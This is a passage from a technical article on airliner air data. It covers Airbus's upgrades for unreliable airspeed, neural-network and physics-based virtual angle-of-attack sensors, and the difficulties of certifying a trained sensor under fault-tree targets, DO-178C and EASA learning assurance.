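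The older procedure, reproduced in a forum post titled *UNRELIABLE SPEED INDIC/ADR CHECK PROC*, left this judgement to the crew in every case of unreliable speed. An FAA directive numbered in 2011 also required a procedure to stop the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors from re-engaging when airspeed sources gave similar data.

With the upgrade, a flag on the speed scale marks an unreliable speed. The fault screen shows the status of all three ADRs and the digital speed, and which source the pilots should select. BEA's final report on Air France 447 had recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning to help crews understand the situation when this kind of monitoring is triggered. Guidance on which source to select might have stopped the left-seat copilot from switching the right-hand display to ADR 3, whose data was still wrong. On the A320 and A330, the pilots still switch sources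 themselves. Airbus plans automatic switching for the A380, as on the A350.

A check with a tolerance of 15 knots cannot detect an ADR that is wrong by 10 knots. It also cannot work during the take-off run, because the wheels carry most of the weight and the lift equation does not give the speed. Airbus uses ground speed for that phase. It told the ATSB in June 2025 that new software for the A330-900 rejects an ADR if its airspeed differs from ground speed by more than 30 knots. The threshold has to be wide because a 30-knot headwind produces the same difference with working probes.

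If the computers detect such an error below 80 knots, they immediately trigger a chime and the message NAV IAS DISCREPANCY. The pilots of 9M-MTK heard no alarm during their take-off run and saw only red flags on their displays. Their aircraft was an A330-300, however, and Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2026), a catalogue of upgrades for airlines, indicates that the flight control software needed for that model has not yet been released.

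### An autopilot that needs less air data

The digital speed removes autoflight's need for two ADRs that agree, since the computers can use it to check the last one.

| Air data still available | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three ADRs that agree | Autoflight available | Autoflight available |
| One ADR, checked against the digital speed | Autoflight lost | Autoflight remains, but without automatic landing |
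| Digital speed only | Autoflight lost | Autoflight remains in selected modes only, without automatic landing |
| None, including the digital speed | Autoflight lost | With slats and flaps retracted, the autopilot holds level flight and heading, and the autothrust keeps the speed near the middle of the flight envelope |

In selected modes, the pilots rather than the flight management computer set targets such as heading and speed. With one ADR or the digital speed alone, the autopilot can still follow a runway's radio beams on a basic instrument approach (Category I), but the pilots must land the aircraft.

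In the mode on the last row, the autothrust uses the values from the pitch and thrust procedure. The computer thus does what pilots previously had to do using the unreliable-airspeed tables, and it needs neither pitot probes nor vanes. This is meant to keep the aircraft stable while the crew works out what has failed. Because the mode does not work with flaps out, a crew that loses all air data on approach would still have to fly by hand.

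Airbus's older A350 compares less favourably on the third row. According to the BEA, it changes to direct law and loses its autopilot when only the back-up speed remains, but this happens only after four other speed sources are lost.

Airbus has also changed how autoflight behaves during failures. On A330s with newer guidance software, the autopilot in alternate law disconnects at 10 knots below the lowest selectable speed or 6 knots above the maximum operating speed. A stall warning disconnects both the autopilot and the flight directors. The flight directors no longer return by themselves after an automatic disconnection, which addresses BEA's objection to the flight director bars that reappeared on Air France 447.

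With the new autopilot, the pilots on that flight would probably not have had to take over in turbulence, though this is only an inference. The vanes worked throughout the first minute, so the digital speed should have been usable. When the computers rejected ADRs 1 and 2, the autopilot could have continued on ADR 3, and then on the digital speed once ADR 3 had also failed. However, the aircraft was an A330-200, and Airbus's catalogue lists this function, called Alternate Autopilot, only for the A330-900.

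### Pitch limits in alternate law

A second upgrade applies when the autopilot does disconnect. On earlier aircraft, alternate law did not limit how high the pilot could raise the nose. Airbus now adds two limits, which apply when the slats and flaps are retracted and vary with altitude.

- θmax is the highest pitch angle the aircraft will reach while the pilot holds the stick back.
- θprot is the highest pitch angle it will maintain with the stick centred.

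Pitch comes from the inertial units, so these limits do not depend on a valid airspeed or angle of attack. Their effect on flight 447 depends on the limit angles, which Airbus's article does not state. For illustration, suppose θmax at 35,000 feet is 6 degrees, one degree more than the unreliable-airspeed procedure prescribes there.

An aircraft's climb angle is its pitch minus its angle of attack. With the nose at 12 degrees and an angle of attack of about 3, flight 447 would have climbed at 9 degrees. At 450 knots through the air, that is about 7,100 feet a minute, close to the 7,000 that BEA recorded. With the nose held at 6 degrees, it would have climbed at 3 degrees, or about 2,400 feet a minute.

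The slower climb matters because the aircraft paid for height with speed. If thrust had exactly balanced drag, climbing 3,000 feet from Mach 0.8 would have reduced its true airspeed from 461 to 380 knots:

√(237² − 2 × 9.81 × 914) = 196 metres per second

At 38,000 feet this corresponds to a calibrated airspeed of about 207 knots, compared with 272 at the start. The displays showed 185 when they agreed again, so the climb accounts for roughly three quarters of the loss, and drag and low thrust for the rest.

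A pitch limit also makes the climb shallower as the aircraft slows and its angle of attack rises. An aircraft with its nose 6 degrees above the horizon flies level when its angle of attack reaches 6 degrees, and descends if the angle of attack increases further. With such a limit, flight 447 would have kept more speed, and its crew would have had more time to respond to the stall warning.

A pilot who kept pulling back on the stick with too little thrust could still have stalled with the nose no higher than the limit. Airbus describes the function as "delaying a potential stall situation". θprot addresses a different problem that BEA had identified, in which an aircraft in alternate law slows towards a stall while nobody touches the stick. Once the nose reached θprot, the aircraft would start to descend instead of raising the nose further.

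### If the vanes are wrong

All of this assumes good angle-of-attack data, except the last row of the table and the pitch limits. Vanes can freeze at an ordinary angle without any sign of damage, as they did on the A321 from Bilbao. The lift equation then gives almost the same speed however fast the plane is flying, because the aircraft's weight changes slowly and the load factor stays near 1 in steady flight.

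If an aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes freeze at 270 knots and its pitot probes then ice up, the digital speed is the only one the pilots have. When they select 250 knots, the autothrust reduces thrust and keeps it low because the computed speed stays at 270. As the real speed falls, the autopilot raises the nose to hold altitude. The frozen vanes show no change in angle, so a stall warning that depends on them may stay silent. The old scale could mislead a pilot into slowing down in the same way, but here the automation would slow the aircraft without anyone touching the controls.

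Airbus's software must be able to recognise some of these failures, since autoflight has a separate mode for the loss of the digital speed. The important question is how reliably it detects two or three vanes that agree on the wrong angle. A working ADR can reveal a disagreement with the digital speed, but the computers cannot tell from those two sources alone which one is wrong. The A350 has more sources to compare, including the engine measurement and an additional angle-of-attack probe that improves the monitoring of the others.

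For older aircraft, the catalogue offers ways to make the vanes less likely to fail. One is a Thales probe for the standby position on the A330 and A340, which replaces two Collins models in which trapped water can freeze. Another is a wiring change for some A330s and A340s on which vanes 1 and 3 share a power supply. Electrical interference can make these aircraft temporarily lose ADRs 1 and 3, and the change separates the two supplies.

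According to the A320 family edition of Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements*, newer warning computers also sound the stall warning in flight whenever the angle of attack reaches the threshold, whatever the airspeed. This removes the airspeed cut-off that silenced the warning on flight 447, though a frozen angle-of-attack vane could still silence it.

### How far the upgrades have spread

Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), a brochure on its voluntary safety upgrades, gives the share of each fleet that has them.

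| Upgrade | A320 family | A330 | A380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot that survives more system failures | 52% | 25% | 91% |
| Digital back-up speed | 31% | 11% | In development |
| Pitch limits in alternate law | 20% | 0% | In development |

An earlier Airbus web page describes the digital speed as available on all its aircraft since 2021, which the A380 column contradicts.

The first row overstates how many aircraft can fly on the digital speed, because the autopilot upgrade also covers failures of the flight management system and the landing gear computers. The A320 family catalogue lists only those two kinds of failure under autopilot availability, not ADR failures. The A380 came with protection against both as standard. The share of aircraft whose autopilot can survive the loss of two ADRs is probably much lower, but Airbus does not give it separately.

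Hardware compatibility and the lack of a mandate seem to limit adoption more than cost does. Airbus supplies the software free for compatible aircraft, estimates that installation takes five hours or less, and requires no simulator training. But the digital speed needs compatible versions of several computers, and some aircraft lack the hardware to run them. About 70% of A330s have guidance computers that can take the autopilot upgrade. After the Bilbao flight, regulators set deadlines for the vane and software changes, but Airbus presents the digital speed and autopilot upgrades as going beyond the requirements, so airlines decide whether to install them.

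Airbus reports that, in service, loss of the autopilot after system failures has fallen by 70% and the digital speed function activates more than once a day across the fleet. The 70% figure combines all the failures the upgrade covers, and Airbus attributes most reported losses of autoflight to the flight management system, so the figure is weak evidence about air data failures.

The second figure is surprisingly high. If 3,000 equipped aircraft each flew eight hours a day, one activation a day would be one per 24,000 flight hours. That is about 400 times the rate of unreliable airspeed in flight that Boeing's team took from service records. Either false airspeeds are much more common than Boeing's rate, or many activations are brief disagreements that crews would never have noticed. Airbus does not say what it counts as an activation or how many were false alarms.

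## Neural networks as air data sensors

The synthetic airspeeds on the 787 and on newer Airbus aircraft still need working angle-of-attack vanes. Researchers have tried to replace the vane with a virtual sensor, which is software that estimates the angle from other onboard measurements. Some of these estimators use the equations of flight. Others use a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on recorded or simulated flights.

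Engineers at the Politecnico di Torino patented an estimator called Smart-ADAHRS (Smart Air Data, Attitude and Heading Reference System), then adapted it for MIDAS, an air data system for small commercial aircraft, funded by the European Union's Clean Sky 2 research programme. MIDAS keeps one pitot-static probe and one temperature probe but has no vanes. Instead, a neural network estimates the angle of attack and the sideslip angle, which is the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side. Needing fewer probes helps on small aircraft and drones, where space is scarce and every heated probe adds weight and draws power.

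### A rough estimate and a learned correction

The Turin method starts from two simple formulas and uses the network only to correct them. Lerro, Brandl and colleagues (2019), in *Preliminary Design of a Model-Free Synthetic Sensor for Aerodynamic Angle Estimation*, give the first estimates as:

α̂ = θ − γ

β̂ = K × n_y / q_c

Here θ is the pitch angle and γ is the angle at which the aircraft climbs. In the second formula, n_y is the sideways acceleration, q_c is the difference between total and static pressure, and K is a constant for the aircraft. Sideslip produces a side force that grows with both q_c and the sideslip angle, so dividing n_y by q_c gives a rough estimate of that angle.

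The first formula holds only in still air with the wings level, and the second ignores the force from the rudder. The network estimates the remaining differences, Δα and Δβ, from 16 inputs.

| Inputs | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| True airspeed | 1 | Pitot-static and temperature probes |
| First estimate of angle of attack | 1 | Pitch, airspeed and vertical speed from satellite navigation |
| Accelerations along three axes | 3 | Inertial unit |
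| Rates of rotation about three axes | 3 | Inertial unit |
| Pitch and bank angles | 2 | Inertial unit |
| Positions of elevator, ailerons, rudder and the small forward wing | 4 | Flight controls |
| Average throttle, and the difference between the two engines | 2 | Engine controls |

The accelerations give the total force on the aircraft. To estimate an angle from that force, the network also needs the airspeed, which determines how much force each degree produces, and the positions of the control surfaces, which produce forces of their own.

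The network has one hidden layer of 24 units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs x by its own weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a sigmoid S, an S-shaped function that flattens out at both ends. The output is a weighted sum of the 24 results:

Δα = b + Σ_j v_j × S(c_j + Σ_i w_ji x_i)

Each neuron has 17 adjustable numbers and each output has 25, so a network that gives both corrections has 24 × 17 + 2 × 25 = 458. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise the error on the training data. After that they stay fixed, so the same inputs always give the same output.

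A theorem guarantees that a network of this type, with enough neurons, can match any continuous function as closely as required over a limited range of inputs. It does not guarantee that 24 neurons are enough, that training will find the right weights, or that the network will be accurate outside that range. The engineers therefore limit the output after training to the range of corrections found in the data. This prevents the network from outputting a 50-degree spike like the one on Qantas flight 72, but it can still be wrong by several degrees within the limits.

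### Manoeuvres for training

The data for MIDAS came from a simulator of a small twin-propeller aircraft modelled on the Piaggio P.180 Avanti. The team split the speed range into several regimes and simulated the same manoeuvres in each: steady flight, repeated climbs and descents, slowing to the stall, pitch and bank angles held constant or swept, turns without bank, steady sideslips, and Dutch roll, an oscillation that combines yawing and rolling. For some manoeuvres they covered the whole range in steps, such as 10 degrees of pitch.

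The engineers scaled every input to between −1 and +1, using the manufacturer's limits rather than the values flown, so any part of the permitted range that no manoeuvre had reached showed up as a gap.

They trained two separate networks, one for each angle, and a single network for both.

| Result in the simulator | Separate networks | Single network | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack: limit containing 95.4% of errors, manoeuvres | 0.41° | 0.43° | 0.75° |
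| Angle of attack: largest error, steady flight | 0.02° | 0.04° | 0.5° |
| Angle of attack: largest error, any test | 1.33° | 3.06° | None given |
| Sideslip: limit containing 95.4% of errors, manoeuvres | 0.82° | 0.66° | 1.5° |
| Sideslip: largest error, steady flight | 0.16° | 0.17° | 0.5° |
| Sideslip: largest error, any test | 2.86° | 3.37° | None given |

The team chose the single network because it needs less computing and leaves only one module to certify, and they judged its errors comparable. That judgment is fair for the quantities in the requirement, but the largest error in angle of attack more than doubled. This still meets the requirement, which sets no limit on the size of 4.6% of the errors. In the 800-second test that produced the 3.06-degree error, 4.6% is about 37 seconds.

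The tests were also fairly easy. They covered steady flight, climbs and descents, held bank angles and flat turns, and the training set included other examples of all four from the same simulator. Lerro and colleagues attribute the larger errors in sideslip to the training data, about 85% of which had sideslip under 1 degree.

### Out of the simulator

*Aerodynamic Angle Estimation* (Lerro, Battipede and colleagues, 2020) reports flight tests of an earlier version on a G70, an Italian ultralight. This version had 13 neurons per angle and no control-surface inputs. It estimated angle of attack from impact pressure and its rate of change, two accelerations, pitch, pitch rate and the first estimate. The team trained one pair of networks on simulated flights of a de Havilland Beaver, a light utility aircraft, and another pair on about 5,200 seconds of manoeuvres in the G70. Vanes on a boom under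 the right wing supplied the true angles.

In the simulator, the standard deviation of the error in angle of attack averaged 0.06 degrees over five tests. In three real flights it averaged 0.78 degrees, about 12 times as much. For sideslip, it averaged 0.08 degrees in the simulator and 2.2 degrees in flight, 27 times as much. The paper describes a good similarity between the simulator and flight results, which overstates the agreement.

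The network was still far better than the formulas alone. In flight, the first estimate of angle of attack was wrong by about 4 degrees on average, and the network reduced this to half a degree or less. For sideslip, it cut the standard deviation from more than 10 degrees to between 1.8 and 2.6.

Several things made real flight harder:

- The engine shook the sensors, the propeller disturbed the air at the booms, and there was some turbulence. The noise in the flight signals was about ten times that in the simulated ones.
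- The vanes that supplied the reference had errors too, and training taught the network to reproduce some of them.
- The instruments recorded between 2 and 50 times a second. The team converted everything to 100 values a second, so many of the 510,000 training entries are interpolations.
- One test flight went beyond the range of impact pressure in the training data, where nothing constrains the network's output.
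- A simulated aircraft can go anywhere in the flight envelope, but a test pilot has to stay within what is safe and practical. The team also left out all flight with the flaps down.

The experiment cannot show how much each of these contributed, because the two aircraft and their manoeuvres were different. Brandl's doctoral thesis, *Techniques for effective virtual sensor development and implementation* (2020), starts from the difference between simulation and flight. Flight data plotted as angle of attack against sideslip typically form a cross, with few points where both are large. Brandl filled the gaps with simulated flights. He also chose training manoeuvres by cross-validation, training on some manoeuvres, testing on the rest, and repeating with other selections. The uncertainty became more uniform, and for angle of attack somewhat lower. For sideslip, the reference measurements were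 too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. Brandl and Battipede (2021) later applied the same selection method to simulated MIDAS data.

### Air that rises or sinks

The MIDAS training data came from simulated flights in still air. Brandl and Battipede (2020), in *Effects of the Wind Field on the Synthetic Measurement*, tested the trained network on simulated flights in steady winds of up to 15 metres per second from every direction. The vertical part of the wind caused the problems. They thought a simple correction could handle vertical winds of up to about 2 metres per second, but above that the errors grew and spread.

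The cause lies in the first estimate, which takes the climb angle from satellite navigation:

γ = arctan(vertical speed / true airspeed)

Satellite navigation measures vertical speed relative to the ground, but angle of attack depends on motion relative to the air. Suppose an aircraft flies at 100 metres per second with its nose 2 degrees up, and climbs only because the air around it is rising at 2 metres per second. The formula gives a climb angle of 1.1 degrees and an angle of attack of 0.9 degrees, when the true angle of attack is 2 degrees. If the air rises at 5 metres per second, the error is 2.9 degrees. Rising air makes the estimate too low, so a stall warning that relies on it could come too late.

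Before each test, the team checked that the inputs lay within the range of the training data. The flights in strong vertical wind passed this check because a first estimate of angle of attack that was wrong by a few degrees was still an ordinary value. A range check cannot detect a false input that is still plausible, such as the one produced by a steady vertical wind.

The researchers then removed the first estimate from the inputs and retrained the network to produce the whole angle. Wind affected the new network much less, but its errors on the test flights grew by several degrees. On the plotted flight, it was about as inaccurate in any wind as the original had been in the strongest. It also lost the safeguard of making only a small, bounded correction to the first estimate. Brandl and Battipede concluded that the best remedy would be to measure vertical speed relative to the surrounding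 air. Aircraft do not usually have this measurement, but a vane provides nearly the same information.

### Putting a number on the uncertainty

An average error over a whole flight does not tell a designer how far one particular reading might be off. Virtual sensors had no agreed method for this, so Brandl, Coppa and Gili (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of a Certifiable Synthetic Sensor for Aerodynamic Angle Estimation*, borrowed one from metrology, the science of measurement. It works as follows:

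1. Take one moment of a simulated flight and the network's inputs at that moment.
2. Add random errors to the inputs, drawn from a normal distribution, and run the network. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the two values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.275% of the resulting errors. Half the distance between them is the expanded uncertainty, and about 95% of readings should fall within it.
4. Repeat for other moments, and group the results by angle of attack and sideslip.

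For example, if the middle 95% of errors at some point ran from −0.6 to +0.8 degrees, the uncertainty there would be 0.7 degrees, just within the 0.75 that MIDAS required. A common shortcut approximates the function as a straight line near each point, but a network's function can curve too sharply for that.

The MIDAS network missed its specification at angles of attack below 5 degrees combined with sideslip beyond −5 degrees, and at angles of attack between 5 and 8 degrees with almost no sideslip. The second region matters more, because an aircraft flying slowly and straight can easily be in it. The uncertainty also varied between moments with the same two angles, usually by less than 1 degree but by up to 3 degrees for angle of attack and 4 for sideslip. A single uncertainty figure for each pair of angles can therefore be misleading, although the researchers thought more data might reduce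 the spread.

The method measures how errors in the inputs pass through the network, but it assumes the simulator describes the aircraft and the air correctly. In the earlier example, air rising at 5 metres per second made the first estimate wrong by 2.9 degrees. The calculated uncertainty doesn't account for such winds unless someone includes them among the random errors.

### Estimators that need no training

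The Turin group has also developed a physics-based estimator, ASSE (Angle of Attack and Sideslip Estimator), which does not depend on data from a particular aircraft. The kind of relation that makes this possible appears in the filters of Janakiraman and colleagues:

dV/dt = (A_x − g sin θ) cos α cos β + (A_y + g sin φ cos θ) sin β + (A_z + g cos φ cos θ) sin α cos β

V is the true airspeed, A_x, A_y and A_z are the accelerometer readings, and φ is the bank angle. The three brackets are the aircraft's acceleration along its own axes, corrected for gravity. Airspeed changes at a rate equal to the component of that acceleration along the aircraft's path through the air. Airspeed and acceleration are measured, so only the two angles are unknown. The equation does not include lift coefficients, weight or wing area, so it applies to any aircraft.

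One equation cannot determine two angles, so a solver has to combine equations from several moments in time. In perfectly steady flight all three brackets are zero and the equation reduces to 0 = 0 whatever the angles are, so an estimator that used this relation alone would need the aircraft to turn or accelerate. A gust would disturb the estimator, but a steady vertical wind would not, because the equation uses only changes in speed.

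Lerro, Gili and Pisani (2022) tested their estimator on simulator data with the errors of a demonstrator's real sensors added. They reported in *Verification in Relevant Environment of a Physics-Based Synthetic Sensor* that it can be effective, with some limitations. Because the equations need accurate pitch and bank, *Implementation of Unscented Kalman Filter and Complementary Filter*, by de Pasquale, Tarascio and colleagues, combines the scheme with two methods of estimating attitude.

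Lerro and de Pasquale, in *Assessment of global and local neural network's performance for model-free estimation*, compared neural networks with an iterative method of solving the equations. They trained the networks on data not tied to any specific aircraft, aiming for a sensor that would work on any flying body without further training. This would remove the weak point of earlier networks, which needed a new set of manoeuvres flown for each aircraft type.

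A third approach puts the aircraft's own aerodynamics into the formula. The Italian manufacturer Leonardo did this for a trainer aircraft with only one angle-of-attack probe, in a system presented at the 2024 congress of the International Council of the Aeronautical Sciences (ICAS). Rovelli, Brandl and colleagues, in *Hybrid Air Data System Architecture*, explain that the static pressure reading went wrong in manoeuvres at high angle of attack, because the existing correction allowed only for Mach number. They wanted a correction that used angle of attack too, but a single probe might fail without anyone noticing. The software therefore compares the probe with a value from the lift equation:

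α = (m g n_z / (q_c S) − C_L0) / C_Lα

This is the equation from Boeing's synthetic airspeed patent, solved for the angle instead of the pressure, with m g for the weight and n_z for the load factor. It omits the term for flaps and other moving surfaces. The pilot never sees this estimate. If it disagrees with the probe, the system goes back to the correction based on Mach number alone. It does the same whenever the flaps are out, because the lift figures apply only with the flaps up and the flap position signal was too unreliable for switching between sets of figures.

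In flight tests in spring 2023, the estimate agreed well with a reference boom on the aircraft's nose in both steady flight and aerobatics, and it agreed best at high speed. The formula helps to explain this, because the angle is usually smaller at high speed. A 5% error in mass changes the angle, measured from zero lift, by 5%, which is 0.1 degrees when the angle is 2 degrees but 0.5 degrees when it is 10. The system met its altitude and airspeed requirements in every flap setting.

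The table below lists these results. For the 13-neuron network, it gives twice the standard deviation to match the MIDAS figures. The aircraft, manoeuvres and reference instruments all differ, so the results cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Estimator | Test | Angle-of-attack error | Sideslip error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-ADAHRS, 13 neurons | Simulated Beaver | 0.01° to 0.28° | 0.01° to 0.32° |
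| Smart-ADAHRS, 13 neurons | Real G70 ultralight | 1.2° to 1.8° | 3.5° to 5.3° |
| MIDAS, 24 neurons | Simulated Piaggio type, still air | Up to 0.43° | Up to 0.66° |
| ASSE | Simulator data with real sensor errors | Effective, with limitations | Effective, with limitations |
| Leonardo lift equation | Real trainer aircraft | Within project requirements | Not estimated |

Only the second row gives figures for a network in real flight. An error of 1.2 to 1.8 degrees may be tolerable on a slow ultralight, but on an A330 in cruise it would be about as large as the margin between normal flight and the stall warning.

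### Can the estimate check the airspeed?

Virtual sensors add redundancy for vanes that ice over, as their supporters claim. However, the Turin networks, ASSE and the Leonardo formula cannot confirm the measured airspeed, because they all use pitot pressure as an input.

Suppose an A330 is cruising at a real speed of 272 knots with a lift coefficient of 0.52, but partly blocked probes show 240 knots. Carrying the same weight at 240 knots would require a lift coefficient of 0.52 × (272 / 240)² = 0.67, so the Leonardo formula would return an angle of attack about 1.5 degrees too high. If a computer put that angle back into the lift equation to check the speed, it would get 240 knots again, because the angle was calculated from that reading.

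A neural network has the same dependence, hidden in its weights. In MIDAS, part of it is visible in the first estimate. An aircraft climbing at 7.6 metres per second (1,500 feet a minute) with a true airspeed of 100 metres per second has a climb angle of 4.3 degrees. If the pitot airspeed reading falls by half, the formula gives 8.6 degrees, and the estimated angle of attack drops by 4.3 degrees. The learned correction would also change, by an amount that can't be predicted without running the network.

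The project's hazard tables, in *Safety Analysis of a Certifiable Air Data System Based on Synthetic Sensors*, show that a loss of static or dynamic pressure also removes the synthetic angles, and that the air data system cannot detect a wrong static pressure by itself. On Air France 447, the vanes kept working after the pitot probes iced up. An aircraft with a MIDAS unit and no vanes would have lost both airspeed and the angles to the same ice. Lerro and colleagues expect aircraft makers to combine conventional and virtual sensors in a redundant system, which would prevent this double loss if some vanes remained.

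What an estimate can check depends on what it leaves out.

| Estimate | Uses pitot pressure | Uses vanes | Can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDAS, ASSE, Leonardo formula | Yes | No | Vanes |
| Synthetic airspeed on the 787, Airbus digital back-up speed | No | Yes | Pitot probes |
| Skin vibration (described below) | No | No | Both, in principle |

A virtual angle of attack would help in a case like the A321 from Bilbao. Two of its vanes had frozen but its airspeed was good, and a network's estimate could have supported the third vane's reading. The estimate would have needed to be accurate, since the true angle had probably moved only about two degrees from the frozen reading. Errors like those on the G70 would have made it hard to tell which vanes were right.

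Janakiraman and colleagues use two filters to estimate airspeed from vanes and inertial sensors, without relying on the pitot probe. In simulation, the filters detected a sudden error of about 2 metres per second immediately but took 30 seconds to flag a very slow drift. The corrected airspeed spiked when the airspeed signal froze, and measurement noise caused false alarms. Their review also describes a method for drones by Hansen and Blanke, which makes two further estimates of airspeed, from satellite ground speed and engine thrust, and checks which value disagrees with the others.

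*Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements* (Smith, Swift and colleagues, 2026), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a learned sensor that uses neither pitot probes nor vanes. An array of vibration sensors fixed to the inside of a vehicle's skin picks up the shaking caused by turbulent air flowing over the outside. A convolutional neural network, a type that detects local patterns in its input, then converts the vibrations into speed and angle of attack.

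In a wind tunnel, the network's mean error was below 2.27 metres per second for speed and 0.44 degrees for angle of attack. That speed error was 0.21% of the airspeed, so the air was moving at about 1,080 metres per second, more than four times as fast as an airliner in cruise. The researchers tested the network on a stretch from the middle of each of 16 runs and trained it on other parts of the same runs, so the training data covered every test condition. Its accuracy in a new run, at airliner speeds, or with ice on the skin remains to be tested.

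## Certifying a learned air data sensor

A neural network can estimate angle of attack accurately on almost every flight and still be denied approval, because regulators limit the frequency of dangerous errors rather than the average error. Engineers have an established way to show that probes and electronics fail rarely enough, but the method for trained networks is still unfinished.

### How rare a wrong angle must be

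Certification rules classify failures by their effect: none, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic failure causes several deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. MIDAS is meant for small commuter aircraft, and the aircraft maker Piaggio set looser targets for it than the 10⁻⁹ per flight hour allowed for a catastrophic failure on a large airliner. *Safety Analysis of a Certifiable Air Data System Based on Synthetic Sensors* applies these targets to angle of attack.

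| Failure | Class | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong angle in flight, no warning | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁶ |
| Angle lost in flight, with a warning | Hazardous | 10⁻⁵ |
| Angle lost on the landing approach, with a warning | Major | Not the limiting case |
| Angle lost early in the take-off run, with a warning | No safety effect, since the crew can stop | None |

The analysis lowers the first row from catastrophic to hazardous if a pilot is flying by hand, presumably because the pilot can notice that the angle of attack and the speed disagree. The A321 from Bilbao is a counterexample, because its copilot was flying by hand and pulling back on the stick while the nose dropped. If stall protection can override the stick, a wrong angle of attack should stay classified as catastrophic whoever is flying.

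### The MIDAS fault tree

A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works down to the parts that could cause it. Engineers add the failure rates when any one of several faults is enough, and multiply them when two parts must fail together. The MIDAS engineers divided the target of 10⁻⁶ equally among three branches (3.3 × 10⁻⁷ each), then divided each share among the parts below it. Next, they filled in the tree again from the bottom, mostly with failure rates from a reliability database.

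| Branch | Part | Share of the target | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitot probe | Heater | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pitot probe | Tube and strut | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pitot probe | Ducts and power cable | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Air data computer | Pressure transducer | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Air data computer | Both circuit boards together | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
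| Input data from the flight controls | All | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | Below 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Wrong angle of attack, no warning** | | **1.0 × 10⁻⁶** | **6.9 × 10⁻⁵** |

The calculated rate is one undetected failure in about 14,500 flight hours, 69 times the permitted rate, and the pitot heater accounts for nearly all of it. This figure is pessimistic because it assumes every heater failure produces a wrong angle, although a cold probe misreads only in ice. However, the paper wrongly marks the tube and the ducts as meeting their shares of the target. The tube's rate is more than six times its share, and the ducts' rate is twice theirs. Even if the heater never failed, the total would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, still slightly over the target.

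The engineers conclude that one unit cannot meet the target and that aircraft should carry two or three. If two units failed independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour would be (6.9 × 10⁻⁵)², or about 5 × 10⁻⁹, well within the limit.

The tree has no branch for a network that gives a wrong angle while every part is working, because the analysis considers only normal operation and loss of function, not degraded performance. Extra units would not help with this kind of error. Each would have the same trained weights and receive the same data from the flight controls, so in strongly rising air they would all be wrong in the same direction. Because they agreed, a voting system would accept their false value, as it did with the two frozen vanes on the A321.

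If the fault tree had a fourth branch for the network, with an equal share, the network would be allowed 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous errors per hour. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that it meets that limit, the developers would need 3 / (2.5 × 10⁻⁷), or 12 million, flight hours without a dangerous error. The earlier Turin network, which flew on an ultralight, was trained on about an hour and a half of real manoeuvres.

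### Why software standards do not settle it

Ordinary flight software could not pass such a test either, so regulators judge it by how its developers built it. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets levels from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for software with no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence. Developers must write down what the software should do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and show their tests exercised the code. DO-254 applies the same approach to complex electronics, and the MIDAS team designed its hardware for level B.

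Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that this approach fits machine learning badly because programmers write the logic of conventional software, whereas a model's behaviour comes from training on data. The MIDAS network, for example, has short code. It multiplies, adds, applies an S-shaped function and limits the result. One set of inputs would run nearly every line, and each line is easy to trace to a requirement. But the angle depends on 458 trained numbers, and no engineer can trace any one of them to a requirement.

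DO-178C and DO-254 can therefore establish that the aircraft runs the network exactly as its developers trained it, but not that they trained it correctly. A requirement such as "95.4% of errors within 0.75 degrees" is far too general to determine the network's 458 parameters. The training data act as the detailed requirements, because they give the right answer for each recorded combination of inputs. If the data include no flight in rising air, the requirements omit it too, although nobody decided to leave it out.

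Industry standards offer little support even for the general requirement. Lerro and colleagues point out that the standard for measuring angle of attack covers only stall protection, and that none exists for sideslip. Each aircraft maker has to work out the accuracy it needs from the functions that will use the angle.

### Learning assurance

EASA's proposed solution is learning assurance, a set of planned steps for finding and correcting errors in the training process. EASA describes it in its guidance on machine learning, a concept paper whose second issue was published in March 2024. Four elements of learning assurance matter most for an air data sensor.

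| Element | What the developer must establish | The MIDAS network |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The conditions in which the network is meant to work | Must include weather and aircraft configuration as well as the ranges of the 16 inputs |
| Data management | Data that are accurate and traceable and that represent the whole domain, with separate data for the final test | All the simulated training flights were in still air |
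| Generalisation | A numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data | The team measured errors on test flights from the same simulator |
| Run-time monitoring | A way to detect in flight that the network has left its domain or is performing badly | A range check on the inputs missed strong vertical wind |

Generalisation is the element closest to the safety target, and statistics provides limits of the kind EASA wants. If a fraction p of n independent test readings is out of tolerance, then with 95% confidence the true fraction is no higher than:

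p + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 15,000 readings, the second term is 0.01. A network that was out of tolerance in 4.6% of the test readings would then be out of tolerance in at most 5.6% of real ones. This bound is useful for checking a requirement like the one MIDAS had, but it is far from showing a rate of one dangerous error in a million hours. The bound holds only if the readings are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as real flights. A hundred readings from one second of steady cruise are nearly the same reading, and a bound from test flights in still air doesn't apply in a storm.

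Airbus Protect, France's national metrology laboratory and the software company Numalis looked for practical ways to satisfy learning assurance in a two-year project called MLEAP. EASA has published the project's final report.

### A fixed network is simpler than its label

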